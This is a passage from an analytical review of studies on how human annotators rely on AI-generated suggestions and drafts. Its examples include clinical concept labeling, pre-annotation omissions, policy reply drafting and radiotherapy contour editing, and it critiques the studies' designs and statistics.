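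One student accepted nearly every suggestion, spending less than a second on each tweet while everyone else took at least seven seconds. The researchers removed this student's labels, which was reasonable for building a dataset but also excluded the clearest case of blind acceptance from the results.

### Choosing from ten labels out of 400,000

Levy and colleagues separate these behaviours much better in *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, because they controlled which suggestions were wrong and logged what people did next. Participants annotated hospital notes, which are full of shorthand. "MS", for instance, can stand for multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis, mental status or medical student. Annotators had to mark each passage that named a clinical concept and link it to the right entry in a vocabulary of over 400,000 concepts. Levy and colleagues call their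 18 participants clinicians, though 14 were third- or fourth-year medical students and the other four had graduated. Each worked for about eight hours in total, much longer than in most laboratory studies of reliance.

In the first stage, the clinicians marked passages themselves, and the model only helped with choosing a label. Levy and colleagues assigned them at random to three groups:

- Five clinicians had no list and searched the vocabulary for every label.
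- Six saw a full list of the model's ten best guesses whenever they marked a passage, and could still search. The right label was among the ten 83% of the time.
- Seven saw a depleted list. It was the same list, except that the researchers had removed the right label for a quarter of the terms whose wording didn't directly match an entry in the vocabulary. This brought the share of lists with a right label down to 73%.

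The clinicians practised on eight short extracts before they started, with feedback after each. The practice lists contained correct labels about as often as the lists in the real task, so each group could learn how good its own list was.

Both kinds of list halved the median time to label a passage, from 6 seconds to 3. When the right label was among the ten, labeling took 2 seconds. When it wasn't, on terms the model couldn't handle, people with the full list took 10 seconds, as long as people with no list. They had evidently noticed that the list didn't help and searched for a label instead. The full-list group also made 12% more annotations than the no-list group (an average of 375 against 337), perhaps because the work tired them less.

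The search log shows how well people judged the lists:

| How often clinicians searched beyond the list | Right label in both lists | Right label in neither list | Right label removed from the depleted list only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full list | 17% | 85% | 15% |
| Depleted list | 17% | 82% | 73% |

The lists did no clear harm on the terms that the model couldn't handle, which were hard for clinicians with or without a list. Recall (the share of gold annotations for which a clinician marked the passage and chose a correct label) had a median of 52% without a list, 49% with the full list and 48% with the depleted one.

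On terms whose right label had been removed from the list, the depleted-list group averaged 53% recall, against 76% in the other two groups. One of those groups had no list, so a list without the right label was worse than no list. The drop fits the 73% search rate. If clinicians who searched found the right label as often as the no-list group, and those who didn't search never found it, recall would be 73% of 76%, or about 55%.

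Levy and colleagues attribute this to the clinicians' expectations. People learn which kinds of term a model handles well and decide whether to search partly on that basis. They expect little from the list for an odd abbreviation, so they search. If the term is familiar, they expect the list to contain the answer, and when it doesn't, some conclude that no better answer exists. One clinician marked "diastolic CHF", a common form of heart failure, as having no matching concept. Others settled for a neighbouring label, such as "ultrasonography" for "echo", when a search for "echocardiogram" would have found the right one.

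Another possible explanation is that people may have found closely related labels good enough, since these remained in the list after the researchers removed the right one. "Ultrasonography" fits this explanation as well as the first. The clinicians who declared that no label existed fit it less well, because they hadn't accepted a related label. But those cases made up only about 4% to 6% of the terms with removed labels, so accepting related labels may well explain many of the errors.

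In either case, the clinicians weren't careless in general. They seem to have checked the model mainly where they expected errors, which works as long as errors occur there. The researchers broke that pattern by removing labels at random, and a new version of the model could break it in a working project. Suppose the shop's old model always put "damaged goods" in its short list when a customer mentioned a crack, but an updated model sometimes leaves it out. Annotators who have learned to trust the list on such messages would probably be slow to search for the missing label.

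### Labels that are already filled in

For the second stage, Levy and colleagues brought the clinicians back and added pre-annotations, each a marked passage with a label. Clinicians could accept a pre-annotation with one click, change its label or delete it. Everyone could also mark passages themselves and label them from the full list of ten labels. The clinicians worked in four new groups. Three people saw no pre-annotations, four saw ordinary ones, five saw ordinary ones with confidence flags, and five saw ordinary ones mixed with extra passages that the model shouldn't have marked.

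These groups are very small, and their stated sizes add up to 17, although the paper reports that the same 18 clinicians took part. Comparisons with the group that had no pre-annotations need particular caution because it had only three people.

The model pre-annotated the 76% of gold-standard passages whose wording exactly matched a term in the vocabulary. It marked all of these passages correctly and gave 85% of them a correct label. The clinicians accepted over 99% of the correct annotations. When a label was wrong, the median clinician left it unchanged 17% of the time.

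Reviewing these passages was therefore well worth the effort. With an overcorrection rate below 1% and an undercorrection rate of 17%, the review was useful as long as clinicians replaced more than about 7% of the labels they rejected with right ones. If they corrected 90% of those labels, the error rate would fall from 15% to below 5%.

The median hides wide differences between people. Most clinicians left 10% to 20% of the wrong labels standing, but one left 8% and another 58%. Skill at the task didn't explain the gap. The clinician who let 58% through had been more accurate than average for their group in the first stage, and the one who let 8% through had found fewer of the gold annotations than average. A project that tests annotators only on unaided work could hire the wrong reviewers. (The study can't show whether differences in effort or in attitudes to AI were responsible.)

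Sometimes many clinicians accepted the same wrong label. Ten accepted the software's link between a patient's persistent cough and "persistence", which the vocabulary defines as a mental trait. Six accepted "balloon dilatation", a procedure, for "apical ballooning", a heart condition. Both labels had plausible names but belonged to the wrong category. The screen showed the category, and a button brought up the definition, but these clinicians evidently didn't use either. A majority vote might not correct errors that so many annotators share.

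The clinicians did somewhat worse with passages that the model shouldn't have marked. On average, the five people who saw these extra annotations kept 33% of them, and the most careful kept 16%. (The paper gives their number as 21 in one place and 32 in another.) Levy and colleagues took the extra annotations from the output of older clinical software, and some were plainly wrong. Three of the five people kept "of the superior segment branch", including the preposition, and two kept a fragment that ran from the end of one sentence into the start of the next. No one in the other groups marked these passages, so the pre-annotations almost certainly caused the errors.

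People who kept more wrongly marked passages also tended to accept more wrong labels. The correlation was 0.70, but the sample was only five people. Seeing wrongly marked passages didn't make people more cautious. The group that saw them accepted about 20% of wrong labels, close to the rate in the other groups.

The confidence flags made no measurable difference either. The model flagged about a third of its labels as low-confidence, and 70% of those were right, compared with 90% of the high-confidence ones, so the flags could have helped clinicians decide where to slow down. But people who saw the flags caught no more wrong labels than people who didn't, even among the low-confidence ones. Some said afterwards that they had paid the flags little attention.

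Pre-annotation saved less time than the clinicians believed. They took a median of 5 seconds to handle a correct pre-annotation, compared with 7 seconds for people labelling the same passage from scratch. When the label was wrong, they took an average of 5 seconds longer than people without pre-annotations, and they spent about 5 more seconds on each passage that the model shouldn't have marked. Fast workers tended to make more errors, and video recordings showed some of the fastest accepting pre-annotations in under a second each, then going back to scan the rest of the note.

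### Labels that the model left out

About a quarter of the passages in the gold standard had no pre-annotation because their wording didn't match any term in the vocabulary. These passages mattered most for the dataset because the model couldn't label them. The median clinician who had pre-annotations marked 58% of them, compared with 74% for the median clinician who didn't.

The second group had only three people, so this gap could easily reflect who happened to be in it. Levy and colleagues therefore compared each clinician with their own work in the first stage, when nobody had pre-annotations, counting only passages that the model would not have pre-annotated. From the first stage to the second, the share of these passages that clinicians marked rose by an average of 4 percentage points among those who still had no pre-annotations and fell by an average of 12 points among those who received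 them. Only one person improved after receiving pre-annotations. A difference this large between the two changes would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.01), but its true size is uncertain because there were so few people.

The difference between clinicians with and without pre-annotations was largest for compound terms, which are made of several words. Clinicians without pre-annotations marked a median of 64% of the compound terms that the model had left out, and clinicians with them marked 31%. All the clinicians without pre-annotations marked "decompensated CHF", a worsening of heart failure, but only half of those with them did. The study doesn't establish why. One plausible reason is that the model had already boxed "CHF", so the phrase looked finished and clinicians didn't consider whether the longer term needed its own label.

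The clinicians were unaware of this. In the exit survey, all of them said that pre-annotations had made it easier to label the remaining passages. One wrote, "I made sure to double check if there were parts that were not annotated", but the share of those passages that this person labelled had dropped from 63% to 37%. Another felt that pre-annotations had freed up attention for the unmarked text, but labelled 62% of the remaining passages, compared with 63% before. If a project manager asks annotators whether they are still reading the whole text, they will probably say yes, whether or not they are.

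Clinicians still had slightly higher recall overall with pre-annotations. Out of 100 gold passages, about 65 had a correct pre-annotation. Clinicians accepted about 64 of these, while unaided clinicians would have labelled about 56 correctly. Of the 24 passages without a pre-annotation, clinicians with pre-annotations marked about 14 and unaided clinicians about 18. Clinicians with pre-annotations therefore labelled about eight more passages correctly in the first group and marked about four fewer in the second.

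That is a good exchange if the hospital wants to search these notes, but a worse one if the labels will train the next model, because most of the gains are on terms the old model could already label and the losses are on terms it couldn't. In many training setups, an unmarked passage counts as an example of text with no concept, so each missed label also trains the new model to overlook the same kind of term.

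### Why a review screen hides omissions

The annotator has to respond to a wrong pre-annotation on screen, even if she only clicks "accept", and the tool records her choice. A missing label has no box or button to respond to, so nobody makes a decision about it and the log contains nothing to examine later. Once the annotator has dealt with the last box, the document looks complete even if labels are missing.

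Undercorrection and overcorrection rates don't count missing labels either, since they cover only suggestions. Two of Levy's clinicians could have the same rates while one added 70% of the missing labels and the other 30%. Seeded errors are usually wrong suggestions too, so they don't help. To measure omissions, the manager has to delete some labels from a fully labelled text and count how many the annotators restore.

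Finding every omission also requires an annotator to search the whole text, which is the work the suggestions were supposed to save. To judge a suggested label, she needs to consider only that label and the text around it. *Does Recommend-Revise Produce Reliable Annotations?* (2022) describes this problem in DocRED, a dataset that records relations between the people, places and other things named in a document. A machine recommended relations, and annotators deleted wrong ones and added missing ones. A document that names 20 things contains 190 pairs to consider, so checking every pair would take about as much work as annotating the document from scratch.

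The DocRED annotators added a few of the most obvious relations and moved on. Relations between things mentioned in the same sentence made up about 20% of all the missing relations, but 45% of those the annotators added. Relations that a reader had to piece together from distant sentences stayed missing more often, and several annotators reviewing the same document would tend to leave out the same ones.

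Fort and Sagot mention a similar result from earlier work by Fort and others, in which annotators marking names in text favoured what the machine had already marked and overlooked names it had missed. Fort and Sagot did not expect this problem in their own experiment because an untagged word would be obvious in part-of-speech tagging.

People also miss labels when they have no suggestions. Levy's unaided clinicians missed about a quarter of the harder passages. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators assigned labels such as "male" or "vegetarian" to speakers based on what they had said, before seeing any language model output. For eight of the nine labels, more than 90% of uses were correct, but for many of the labels the annotators found only about half of the cases they should have. The model later found some of the missed cases, including a speaker who complained that a dish didn't look vegetarian.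 A large number of missing labels in a finished dataset therefore doesn't prove that suggestions caused them.

Language models show the same imbalance when they act as reviewers. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) gave models answer keys for vocabulary exercises, some with two wrong entries added and others with two right entries removed. One small model, Qwen2.5-7B, caught 71% of the added entries but restored only 10% of the removed ones. It also struck out about two entries from each error-free key. *One note in three* (2026) reports that models checking medical notes against consultation transcripts reliably identified notes with added or altered content, but did little better than chance when content was missing.

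These results come from models, so they can't show why people miss things. They do suggest that boredom or laziness isn't the whole explanation, since models have neither and are still much worse at detecting missing entries than wrong ones. Using a second model to check annotators' work might therefore catch many of the remaining wrong labels but still miss most of the omissions.

### Forms with a fixed set of fields

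Some projects avoid open-ended marking by having annotators fill in a form. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants*, studied one such project, the Global Terrorism Database, whose staff record details of attacks from news reports. The experiment covered nine fields, including country, exact location, weapon type, and numbers of people killed and wounded. The annotators, who all had at least a master's degree, filled in these fields for 212 sets of news reports, with suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini in one condition and without them in the other.

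The suggestions cut annotation time by 25%. The annotators used them 60% of the time according to the paper's abstract, or two thirds of the time according to its main text. They accepted the suggested country 92% of the time, but the suggested location only 40% of the time. Gu and colleagues attribute the difference to how clearly the project defines each field. The meaning of "country" is clear, but a "location" can be anything from a region to a village. In one case from Myanmar, the model gave the wider administrative area, but the experts preferred the name of the village.

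Gu and colleagues don't separate right suggestions from wrong ones, so these figures show how often people used the model's output but not whether they relied on it appropriately. The 92% rate for country is probably harmless, because the model is likely to get the country right. The 40% rate for location could mean that people carefully rejected vague answers, or it could include many vague answers that they should have rejected.

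In the study's unaided condition, annotators who couldn't see the model's answers gave the same answer as the model over 55% of the time. If 55% would have matched anyway, much of the 60% or so that people accepted wasn't due to the model's influence. The true overlap may be higher, because the comparison counted answers as the same only if their wording matched after small adjustments for capitals, punctuation and spacing. An annotator who wrote "police car" where the model had "police vehicle" would count as disagreeing.

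Gu and colleagues also found that annotators agreed with the model about as often as they agreed with each other, and concluded that its suggestions were nearly as useful as a human colleague's. But an annotator and the model could have chosen the same wrong answer, such as an early casualty count that later reports revised. The experiment provides good evidence that suggestions save trained annotators time, but it doesn't show how many of the model's errors those annotators let into the database.

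This gap matters because of the errors the model probably made. When the reports don't mention a detail, the right entry is "not available". Gu and colleagues tested eight other language models on such cases, and most of them gave that answer only about a quarter of the time and otherwise made up a value. About half of the models' "not available" answers were wrong because the reports did contain the detail. GPT-4o-mini was not among the eight, but if it behaved similarly, the annotators must have seen many invented values and many wrong "not available" entries. It would have been most useful to know how often they corrected each kind.

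A form at least makes the false blanks visible. If the model overlooks the number of people wounded, the annotator sees "not available" beside "wounded" and can check the reports for a number. In an open text, nothing would mark the omission. But the form doesn't show every omission. The field for the type of attack accepts more than one answer, so an entry of "bombing" can look complete even if the attackers also took hostages.

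In a similar project, *Digital Registrar* (2026), two pathologists filled in forms about cancer cases by editing a language model's draft, then redid 196 of the cases without it. On average, their agreement hardly changed, which is evidence against the draft strongly influencing their answers. But they may have remembered some of the draft's answers from the first round. Agreement would also stay the same if both overlooked the same detail in both rounds. A stricter test would give the cases to pathologists who had never seen the draft and count the details that only they recorded.

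## What do annotators do with a drafted answer?

An annotator can accept part of a drafted answer, so parts of a wrong draft can end up in the dataset. Ashktorab and colleagues studied what people do with such drafts by asking 34 employees of a large multinational company to write replies to questions about personnel policy. About a quarter worked in human resources, and the others included engineers, managers and designers. Each employee answered eight questions, for a total of 272 replies.

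Every question came at the end of a short conversation with a support agent. Participants had a reference document, averaging 555 words, and a draft of the agent's next reply. The drafts came from Flan-T5-XXL, a Google model from 2022, and from a version fine-tuned for this kind of dialogue. Both are much weaker than current models. The researchers searched 302 conversations for four with complete, accurate drafts and four with drafts that the document didn't support. One of the unsupported drafts said an employee could pay for a private hotel stay with the company credit card, although the policy requires a personal card for such bookings.

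Participants mostly told sound drafts from unsupported ones. Raters judged that participants had used about 92% of the sound drafts (roughly 125 of 136) and 13% of the unsupported ones (roughly 18 of 136). But the conditions favoured careful checking, because the researchers had warned participants that the AI might be wrong, the documents were short enough to read in a few minutes, and half of the drafts were wrong.

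The researchers scored each reply with six yes-or-no questions on whether it was faithful to the document, accurate and complete. The average score was 5.77 out of 6 with sound drafts and 4.34 with unsupported ones. People copying wrong drafts can explain only part of this gap. Over 136 replies, a gap of 1.43 points comes to about 194 points. Even if all 18 replies that used an unsupported draft had scored zero, they would account for only about 104 of those points, so people who had not used the draft lost at least 90.

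Some of those points probably reflect harder questions. In one question, an employee asks how many days of maternity leave she gets, and the gold reply is that the agent doesn't know and she should ask her manager. In another, the employee's message is so garbled that the gold reply begins by guessing what it means. Both came with unsupported drafts. No question appeared with a sound draft for some people and an unsupported one for others, so the study can't separate the effect of a bad draft from that of a difficult question. A control group that answered the same questions without drafts would have helped.

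### Three steps meant to slow people down

Ashktorab and colleagues also tested three cognitive forcing functions, interface steps meant to make people think before they use a suggestion. They assigned each participant to one of them and applied it on half of that person's tasks:

- Answer first: the participant wrote a reply before seeing the draft, then could keep it, take the draft or combine the two.
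- Read first: the participant saw the reference document on its own before seeing the question and the draft.
- Highlighted passages: the interface coloured the sentences of the document that were closest in meaning to the draft.

None of the steps gave statistically significant protection against unsupported drafts, measured by either the quality of the replies (p = 0.157) or how often people used the drafts (p = 0.117). The paper still lists an improvement in overall quality among its findings, based on a difference with p = 0.079.

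The highlighting marks text that resembles the draft, which isn't necessarily the text that answers the question, and this weakness would matter even in a larger study. If a draft for the kettle message wrongly cited the 14-day limit, the tool would highlight the sentence about 14 days, which would seem to confirm the draft to the annotator. One participant complained that the highlights almost never covered the part of the document with the answer. When annotators read the document first, they don't yet know what to look for. One participant found reading first repetitive, since the same document came up again on the next page.

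Ashktorab and colleagues suspect that asking people to answer first backfired. They suggest that people found it tiring to write their own replies and compensated by relying more on the drafts when they didn't have to answer first. The evidence comes from tasks without either step, which were the same for both groups. On these tasks, the answer-first group used 61% of drafts and the highlighting group used 42% (p = 0.09). This difference may be due as much to low use in the highlighting group as to high use in the answer-first group, since people used about 52% of drafts overall. A separate test shows that the effect of having a step on screen depended on which step it was (p = 0.008), but it doesn't establish why.

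A better comparison would be between the answer-first group's own tasks with and without the step. An earlier version of the study makes this possible. Ashktorab, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Text Generation*, reported on 11 people who all had the answer-first step. They are almost certainly the answer-first group of the later paper, because their rate of use without the step works out at exactly the same 61%. The regression coefficients in the earlier paper convert neatly into counts:

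| Answer-first group (11 people) | With the step | Without the step |
|---|---|---|
| Sound drafts used | 19 of 22 | 22 of 22 |
| Unsupported drafts used | 2 of 22 | 5 of 22 |
| Average quality with sound drafts | 5.8 | 6.0 |
| Average quality with unsupported drafts | 4.8 | 3.9 |

People used three fewer sound drafts and three fewer unsupported ones when they had to answer first. Answering first seems to have made them less inclined to use any draft, without making them better at telling which ones to use. A simpler explanation than fatigue is that a person who has already written a reply has less need for a draft. To show that people were compensating for earlier effort, the researchers would have to compare tasks that came after an answer-first task with those that came before one.

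The quality scores are more encouraging. When people answered first, their replies were almost a point better with unsupported drafts and only slightly worse with sound ones. The follow-up test on the improvement with unsupported drafts gave p = 0.09. Eleven people are too few to confirm or rule out an effect of this size, so the study doesn't show that answering first is ineffective for drafted text.

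### Five ways to use a wrong draft

Ashktorab and colleagues found that people who did use an unsupported draft used it in five ways. The invented examples below start from the wrong draft for the kettle message: "I'm sorry to hear that. Our returns window is 14 days, so we can't take it back."

| What the annotator does | What she submits |
|---|---|
| Exact copy | The draft, unchanged |
| Minor edit | "I'm so sorry to hear that! Our returns window is 14 days, so unfortunately we can't take the kettle back." |
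| Removal | "I'm sorry to hear that. We can't take it back." |
| Appending the correct answer | The draft, followed by "You can return items that arrived damaged within 60 days." |
| Adding other text from the document | The draft, followed by "Please keep your receipt for all returns." |

The minor edit improves the tone but leaves the error in place. It would still look like diligent work to a project manager who checks only whether annotators change the drafts. Deleting "14 days" can make matters worse, because it removes the only detail a later reviewer could have checked against the policy and leaves the wrong refusal. Adding a true sentence about receipts makes the reply look better grounded in the document than it is.

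The paper gives an example of each of the five kinds but doesn't count how often each occurred. Counts would not have meant much, because there were only about 18 uses of unsupported drafts in total.

Appending the correct answer deserves a closer look because it can seem harmless. The annotator has found the right rule, and the reply contains it. But a language model learns from such a reply one piece at a time. In ordinary fine-tuning, training raises the probability of each word in the reply, given the question, the document and the words before it. For a reply made of a wrong part W followed by a right part R, the quantity that training tries to reduce is

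loss = −log P(W | question, document) − log P(R | question, document, W)

The first term is the same as if the annotator had submitted the wrong draft alone, so her correction does not weaken the training to answer questions like this with "we can't take it back". The second term trains the model to state the 60-day rule after it has already refused the return. If she had put the correct rule first and left the draft below it, the model would learn to state the correct rule and then contradict it. Neither version marks the wrong sentence as a mistake, so she would have to delete it.

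A quality score can hide this. An appended reply contains information from the document, addresses the question, includes everything in the gold answer and leaves nothing out, so it could get four of the six points. An exact copy of the wrong draft might get one. From its score, the appended reply looks like a fairly good answer with a flaw, and that score is close to the average for all replies to unsupported drafts.

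The counts in the table above suggest that people rarely added the draft to a reply that was already correct, though someone might do so to be safe. Only people who answered first had a finished reply before they saw the draft, and only two of their replies used an unsupported draft. Ashktorab and colleagues nevertheless describe people as "often" adding the draft to a correct reply, and they see this as a possible drawback of forcing functions.

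The paper quotes what appears to be one of those two replies, which failed in a different way. The question was whether someone who had retired and taken a new job needed to sign up for the new employer's benefits. The participant first wrote that they didn't have that information. After seeing a draft that said yes and warned of reduced benefits, they replaced their answer with a reworded version of the draft, without ever pressing the copy button. Answering first didn't stop them from adopting the draft, perhaps because "I don't know" is an easy answer to give up.

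### What the copy button missed

Ashktorab and colleagues compared the copy-button log with the raters' judgements:

| | Pressed the copy button | Did not press it |
|---|---|---|
| Raters judged that the reply used the draft | 97 | 45 |
| Raters judged that it did not | 10 | 120 |

The log matched the raters' judgments on 217 of 272 tasks, or 80%. Based on the log alone, people used 39% of the drafts, while the raters put it at 52%. Button presses were a fairly good sign of use, since 97 of 107 led to a reply that drew on the draft. The absence of a press was much less informative, because 45 of the 142 uses, nearly a third, happened without one.

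Those 45 replies probably have several explanations. Some people reworded the draft, as the participant with the retirement question did. Others may have selected the text and copied it with the keyboard, which a log of button presses wouldn't record. A few may have written correct replies independently. In the 10 opposite cases, people copied a draft and then decided against it. One of them submitted a reply that began with "No" where the draft had begun with "Yes".

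The table doesn't separate sound drafts from unsupported ones, so it can't show how often the log missed the use of an unsupported draft, which matters most for data quality. People used only about 18 unsupported drafts in total, so at least 27 of the 45 missed uses must have involved sound drafts. The log missed at least one use of an unsupported draft and may have missed all of them.

A tool could do better by comparing the submitted reply with the draft word by word. This would catch keyboard copying and minor edits, and ignore text that the annotator pasted and later deleted. It would still miss most rewording and count some independent replies as copies. Ashktorab and colleagues suggest having a language model judge whether a reply used the draft, with people overseeing it. They didn't test this, and it would need checking against human raters before use.

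### Ignoring a sound draft

Only about 11 replies ignored a sound draft. Many of the people who wrote them copied from the reference document instead, whether or not the passage answered the question. In an example from Ashktorab and colleagues, an employee asks whether switching to a flexible schedule will affect their vacation. The draft correctly explained in two short sentences that vacation would then depend on hours worked and years of service. One participant ignored it and pasted in a long section on how many vacation days people get after a given number of years.

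This kind of reply is accurate in that every sentence comes from the policy, but as a training example it teaches the model to answer a simple question with a page of rules. Some annotators who used a sound draft also padded it with rules. One put several sentences on eligibility and Medicare before a correct draft about the deadline for a reimbursement form.

The quality score barely reflects the problem, because it has a question on whether the reply addresses what the employee asked but none on length or irrelevant material from the document. A long extract that includes the answer could score 6 out of 6. Ashktorab and colleagues point out that copying from the document kept replies accurate but often made them redundant, and the earlier paper proposes an alert for replies that are much longer than the question needs. This seems sensible, although nobody in these studies tried it.

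### Do people fall into four types?

Ashktorab and colleagues also sorted participants into four types by how they treated drafts over all eight tasks, and compared the types on the total quality of their replies, scored out of 48.

| Type | Used an unsupported draft | Used a sound draft | People | Average total quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under-relier | Never | Never | 13 | 42.8 |
| Appropriate relier | Never | At least once | 9 | 43.3 |
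| Over-relier | At least once | At least once | 6 | 36.0 |
| Both | At least once | Never | 6 | 34.3 |

The table's counts of people can't be right. It lists 19 who never used a sound draft. Each of them saw four, so they would have ignored 76 sound drafts, but the whole group of 34 ignored only about 11. At most two people could have ignored all four of theirs. Even if "under-relier" meant someone who ignored at least one sound draft, there could be at most 11.

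The earlier paper has the same inconsistency. Ashktorab and colleagues class 4 of their 11 participants as never having used a sound draft. But participants used all 22 sound drafts that appeared without the answer-first step. Each participant should have had two of those, so all 11 must have used at least one. It isn't clear what went wrong in the classification.

The other half of the classification fits the data. The table shows that 12 people used at least one unsupported draft, which could easily account for the 18 uses, and the other 22 used none. So over-reliance was concentrated in about a third of the participants. Similarly, in Levy's study of hospital notes, the share of wrong labels left uncorrected varied among clinicians.

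There is a second problem, in the statistical test. The paper reports a very large difference in quality between the types, F(3, 268) = 110. F compares the variation between groups with the variation within them, and the second number in brackets should be the number of independent scores minus the number of groups. Here it is 272 − 4, as if each task had supplied its own score. But the totals belong to people, and there are only 34 of them, so the number should be 30. If the analysis simply entered each person's total eight times, the corrected value is

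F = 110 × 30 ÷ 268 ≈ 12.3

This is about a ninth of the published figure but still far too large to attribute to chance. The types differed in quality, at least between the two halves of the table. The 12 people who used an unsupported draft averaged about 35 points, and the other 22 averaged about 43.

Much of that gap follows from how the researchers defined the groups. Someone who submits a wrong draft gets a low score for that reply. If each wrong draft lowers a person's score by four or five points, and the 12 submitted an average of one and a half each, those replies alone would lower their scores by 6 to 7.5 points on average. The remaining gap is little evidence that they were worse at the rest of the work.

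Ashktorab and colleagues also conclude from the types that under-reliance may do less harm in drafting than in simple decisions, because under-reliers wrote replies nearly as good as those of appropriate reliers. The comparison doesn't support this conclusion, because most of the 13 "under-reliers" must in fact have used sound drafts, and the two groups may have behaved in much the same way. The claim could still be true, since an annotator with a good document and enough time can write a good reply without help. The main drawback would then be the time she spends on it.

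### Editing an outline instead of a text

Doctors who plan radiotherapy do similar editing on images. A model outlines an organ or a tumour on a scan, and a clinician corrects the outline. In *A multi-centre real-world evaluation of AI-assisted organ at risk contouring* (2026), the first reviewers rated 396 sets of outlines of healthy organs that the radiation should spare. They judged that 16% needed no edits, 64% minor edits, 16% moderate edits and 3.5% major ones. The model appears to have done well, but these ratings can't rule out that some reviewers made only small edits because they underestimated large errors.

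Guberina, Khouya and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy*, measured what remains after such edits. During treatment for bladder cancer, the bladder changes shape between scans, so software carries the outline of the target region over from an earlier scan to a new one. The researchers chose ten treatment sessions and produced three starting outlines for each, two with algorithms that adapt the outline to the new anatomy and one by copying it unchanged. Thirteen physicians corrected all the outlines in random order over three sittings, without knowing how each had been made. The researchers then examined 13 patches of surface where the two algorithms disagreed by more than 5 mm. Nearby landmarks, such as the edge of a bone, showed where the outline should have been.

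The physicians edited in the right direction but stopped too soon. On average about 70% of the original error remained, so an outline that was 10 mm off would still be about 7 mm off after correction. The most effective physician left 43% of the error, and the least effective hardly reduced it. Physicians with more than two years' experience left about 12 or 13 percentage points less of the error than beginners did.

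Each physician corrected the same patch from two different starting outlines, and the resulting 169 pairs show how much the final outline depended on the starting one. In 119 pairs, the physician made the larger correction to the worse outline, so they had evidently noticed a difference. Even so, the outline that started out worse also finished worse in 151 pairs (89%), which looks a lot like anchoring.

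Anchoring may not be the only cause. The physicians had about ten minutes per case, and the region to be treated includes tissue around the tumour that has no visible border. A physician who can't tell where the edge belongs can reasonably leave it alone. The patches were also unusual, since the researchers picked them because the algorithms disagreed there. Over the rest of the surface, the two outlines typically differed by only about 2 mm. The physicians left a similar share of that smaller difference in place, about 75%.

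On the personnel questions, by contrast, people rejected 87% of the wrong drafts outright. Differences between the tasks may explain this. An annotator who finds the 60-day rule can delete the draft, write a new sentence and check it against the policy, whereas a physician drags a line towards a blurred edge and has to judge where to stop. The two studies also measured different things, since a yes-or-no rating of whether a reply used the draft doesn't measure how much of an error remained after an edit.

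A project that collects written replies could borrow the paired design. The shop could give some annotators the kettle message with a draft that cites 14 days and others the same message with a draft that cites 60, then count the replies in each group that refuse the return. With enough annotators, the difference between the groups would show how much the draft influenced the answer.

When Guberina and colleagues merged all 13 physicians' corrections into a consensus outline, about 62% of the error remained, which was not clearly better than the 70% for individuals. In a smaller study of prostate cancer, Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues (2025, *Clinical validation of AI-assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning*) found that two experienced oncologists agreed much more closely when they edited a model's outlines than when they drew their own. Their agreement on the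 target region rose from 0.78 to 0.89, on a scale where 1 means identical outlines. But their edited outlines of the target and the rectum were generally no more accurate than their hand-drawn ones when compared with a reference that a panel of specialists had agreed on.

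## Why do annotators leave errors uncorrected?

An annotator may accept a wrong suggestion because she didn't check it, because she checked it and believed it was right, or because rejecting it would have meant extra work. Beck and colleagues tested several possible causes with 2,784 participants in their experiment with emissions figures. They took their hypotheses from survey research, where one person often verifies the code another has given to a respondent's answer.

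The participants were crowd workers in the United States. Each saw ten tables from company reports, each with a claim such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI." (Scope 3 covers greenhouse gases from a company's value chain, excluding those from its own operations and the electricity it buys.) The researchers, not an AI, wrote these values by hand and based the wrong ones on mistakes that language models had made with similar tables.

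The design crossed three factors and assigned participants at random to the eight combinations:

- Effort: half the participants had to type the right value whenever they flagged a suggestion, and the other half only had to click "incorrect".
- First impressions: the first three suggestions were either all right or all wrong.
- Pay: half the participants could earn a bonus of £0.75, on top of a fee of £1.95, if they were among the most accurate 10%.

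Only the last seven suggestions counted towards the scores. Everyone saw the same seven, of which four were wrong and three were right. Someone who flagged all seven as wrong would have scored 57%, and the participants averaged about 67%, so they found the task hard.

Beck's dissertation, *Improving Annotation Quality* (2025), gives regression coefficients from an earlier version of the analysis. The table below converts them into approximate percentage points, assuming that both correction rates were around a third, which fits the reported accuracy. The first three rows average over the other two factors.

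| | Undercorrection rate | Overcorrection rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had to type the right value | +5 | −7 | +1 |
| First three suggestions wrong, not right | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Could earn a bonus | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| More favourable attitude to AI | +7 | −3 | −3 |

The undercorrection figures have a margin of error of about 2 points in the first three rows and about 3 in the last.

### The extra work of typing a correction

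Survey researchers know that people who have learned that a "yes" leads to follow-up questions start answering "no". Beck and colleagues expected annotators to avoid work in the same way, and the results partly bear this out. People who had to type the right value flagged fewer suggestions. They let more wrong ones through, but they also flagged fewer right ones by mistake. With four wrong and three right suggestions, the effect on accuracy is

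change in accuracy = −(4 × change in undercorrection + 3 × change in overcorrection) ÷ 7

By the table's figures, people lose 4 × 5 = 20 from the wrong suggestions and gain 3 × 7 = 21 from the right ones, so the two effects almost cancel out. People can therefore miss more errors without becoming less accurate overall.

In the raw comparison, people who had to type corrections were slightly more accurate, at 68% against 66% (p = 0.028), while the regression shows no clear difference. The two results are compatible because the regression compares people who took about the same total time. Beck notes that people spent longer when they had to type, so someone who typed corrections and still finished as fast as someone who didn't probably spent less time reading the tables. Adjusting for time may therefore hide part of the benefit. The raw comparison is the better guide for a project manager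 who wants to know what happens when she adds the requirement, because people were randomly assigned to type or not.

In the more alarming 2025 abstract, Beck and colleagues claim that the requirement reduced "human engagement" and made people more likely to accept wrong suggestions. The data support the claim about wrong suggestions but not really the one about engagement, because many of the missing clicks on "incorrect" would have been mistakes, and participants who faced the requirement spent more time on the task. The abstract of the 2026 journal version no longer mentions engagement, but it still doesn't say that overcorrection fell too.

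It isn't clear why overcorrection fell. People may have become more reluctant to flag anything they weren't sure about. Having to find the right value may also have made them look at the table again, and some then saw that the suggestion was right. But a second look alone should also have helped them catch wrong suggestions, and they caught fewer, so reluctance must be at least part of the explanation.

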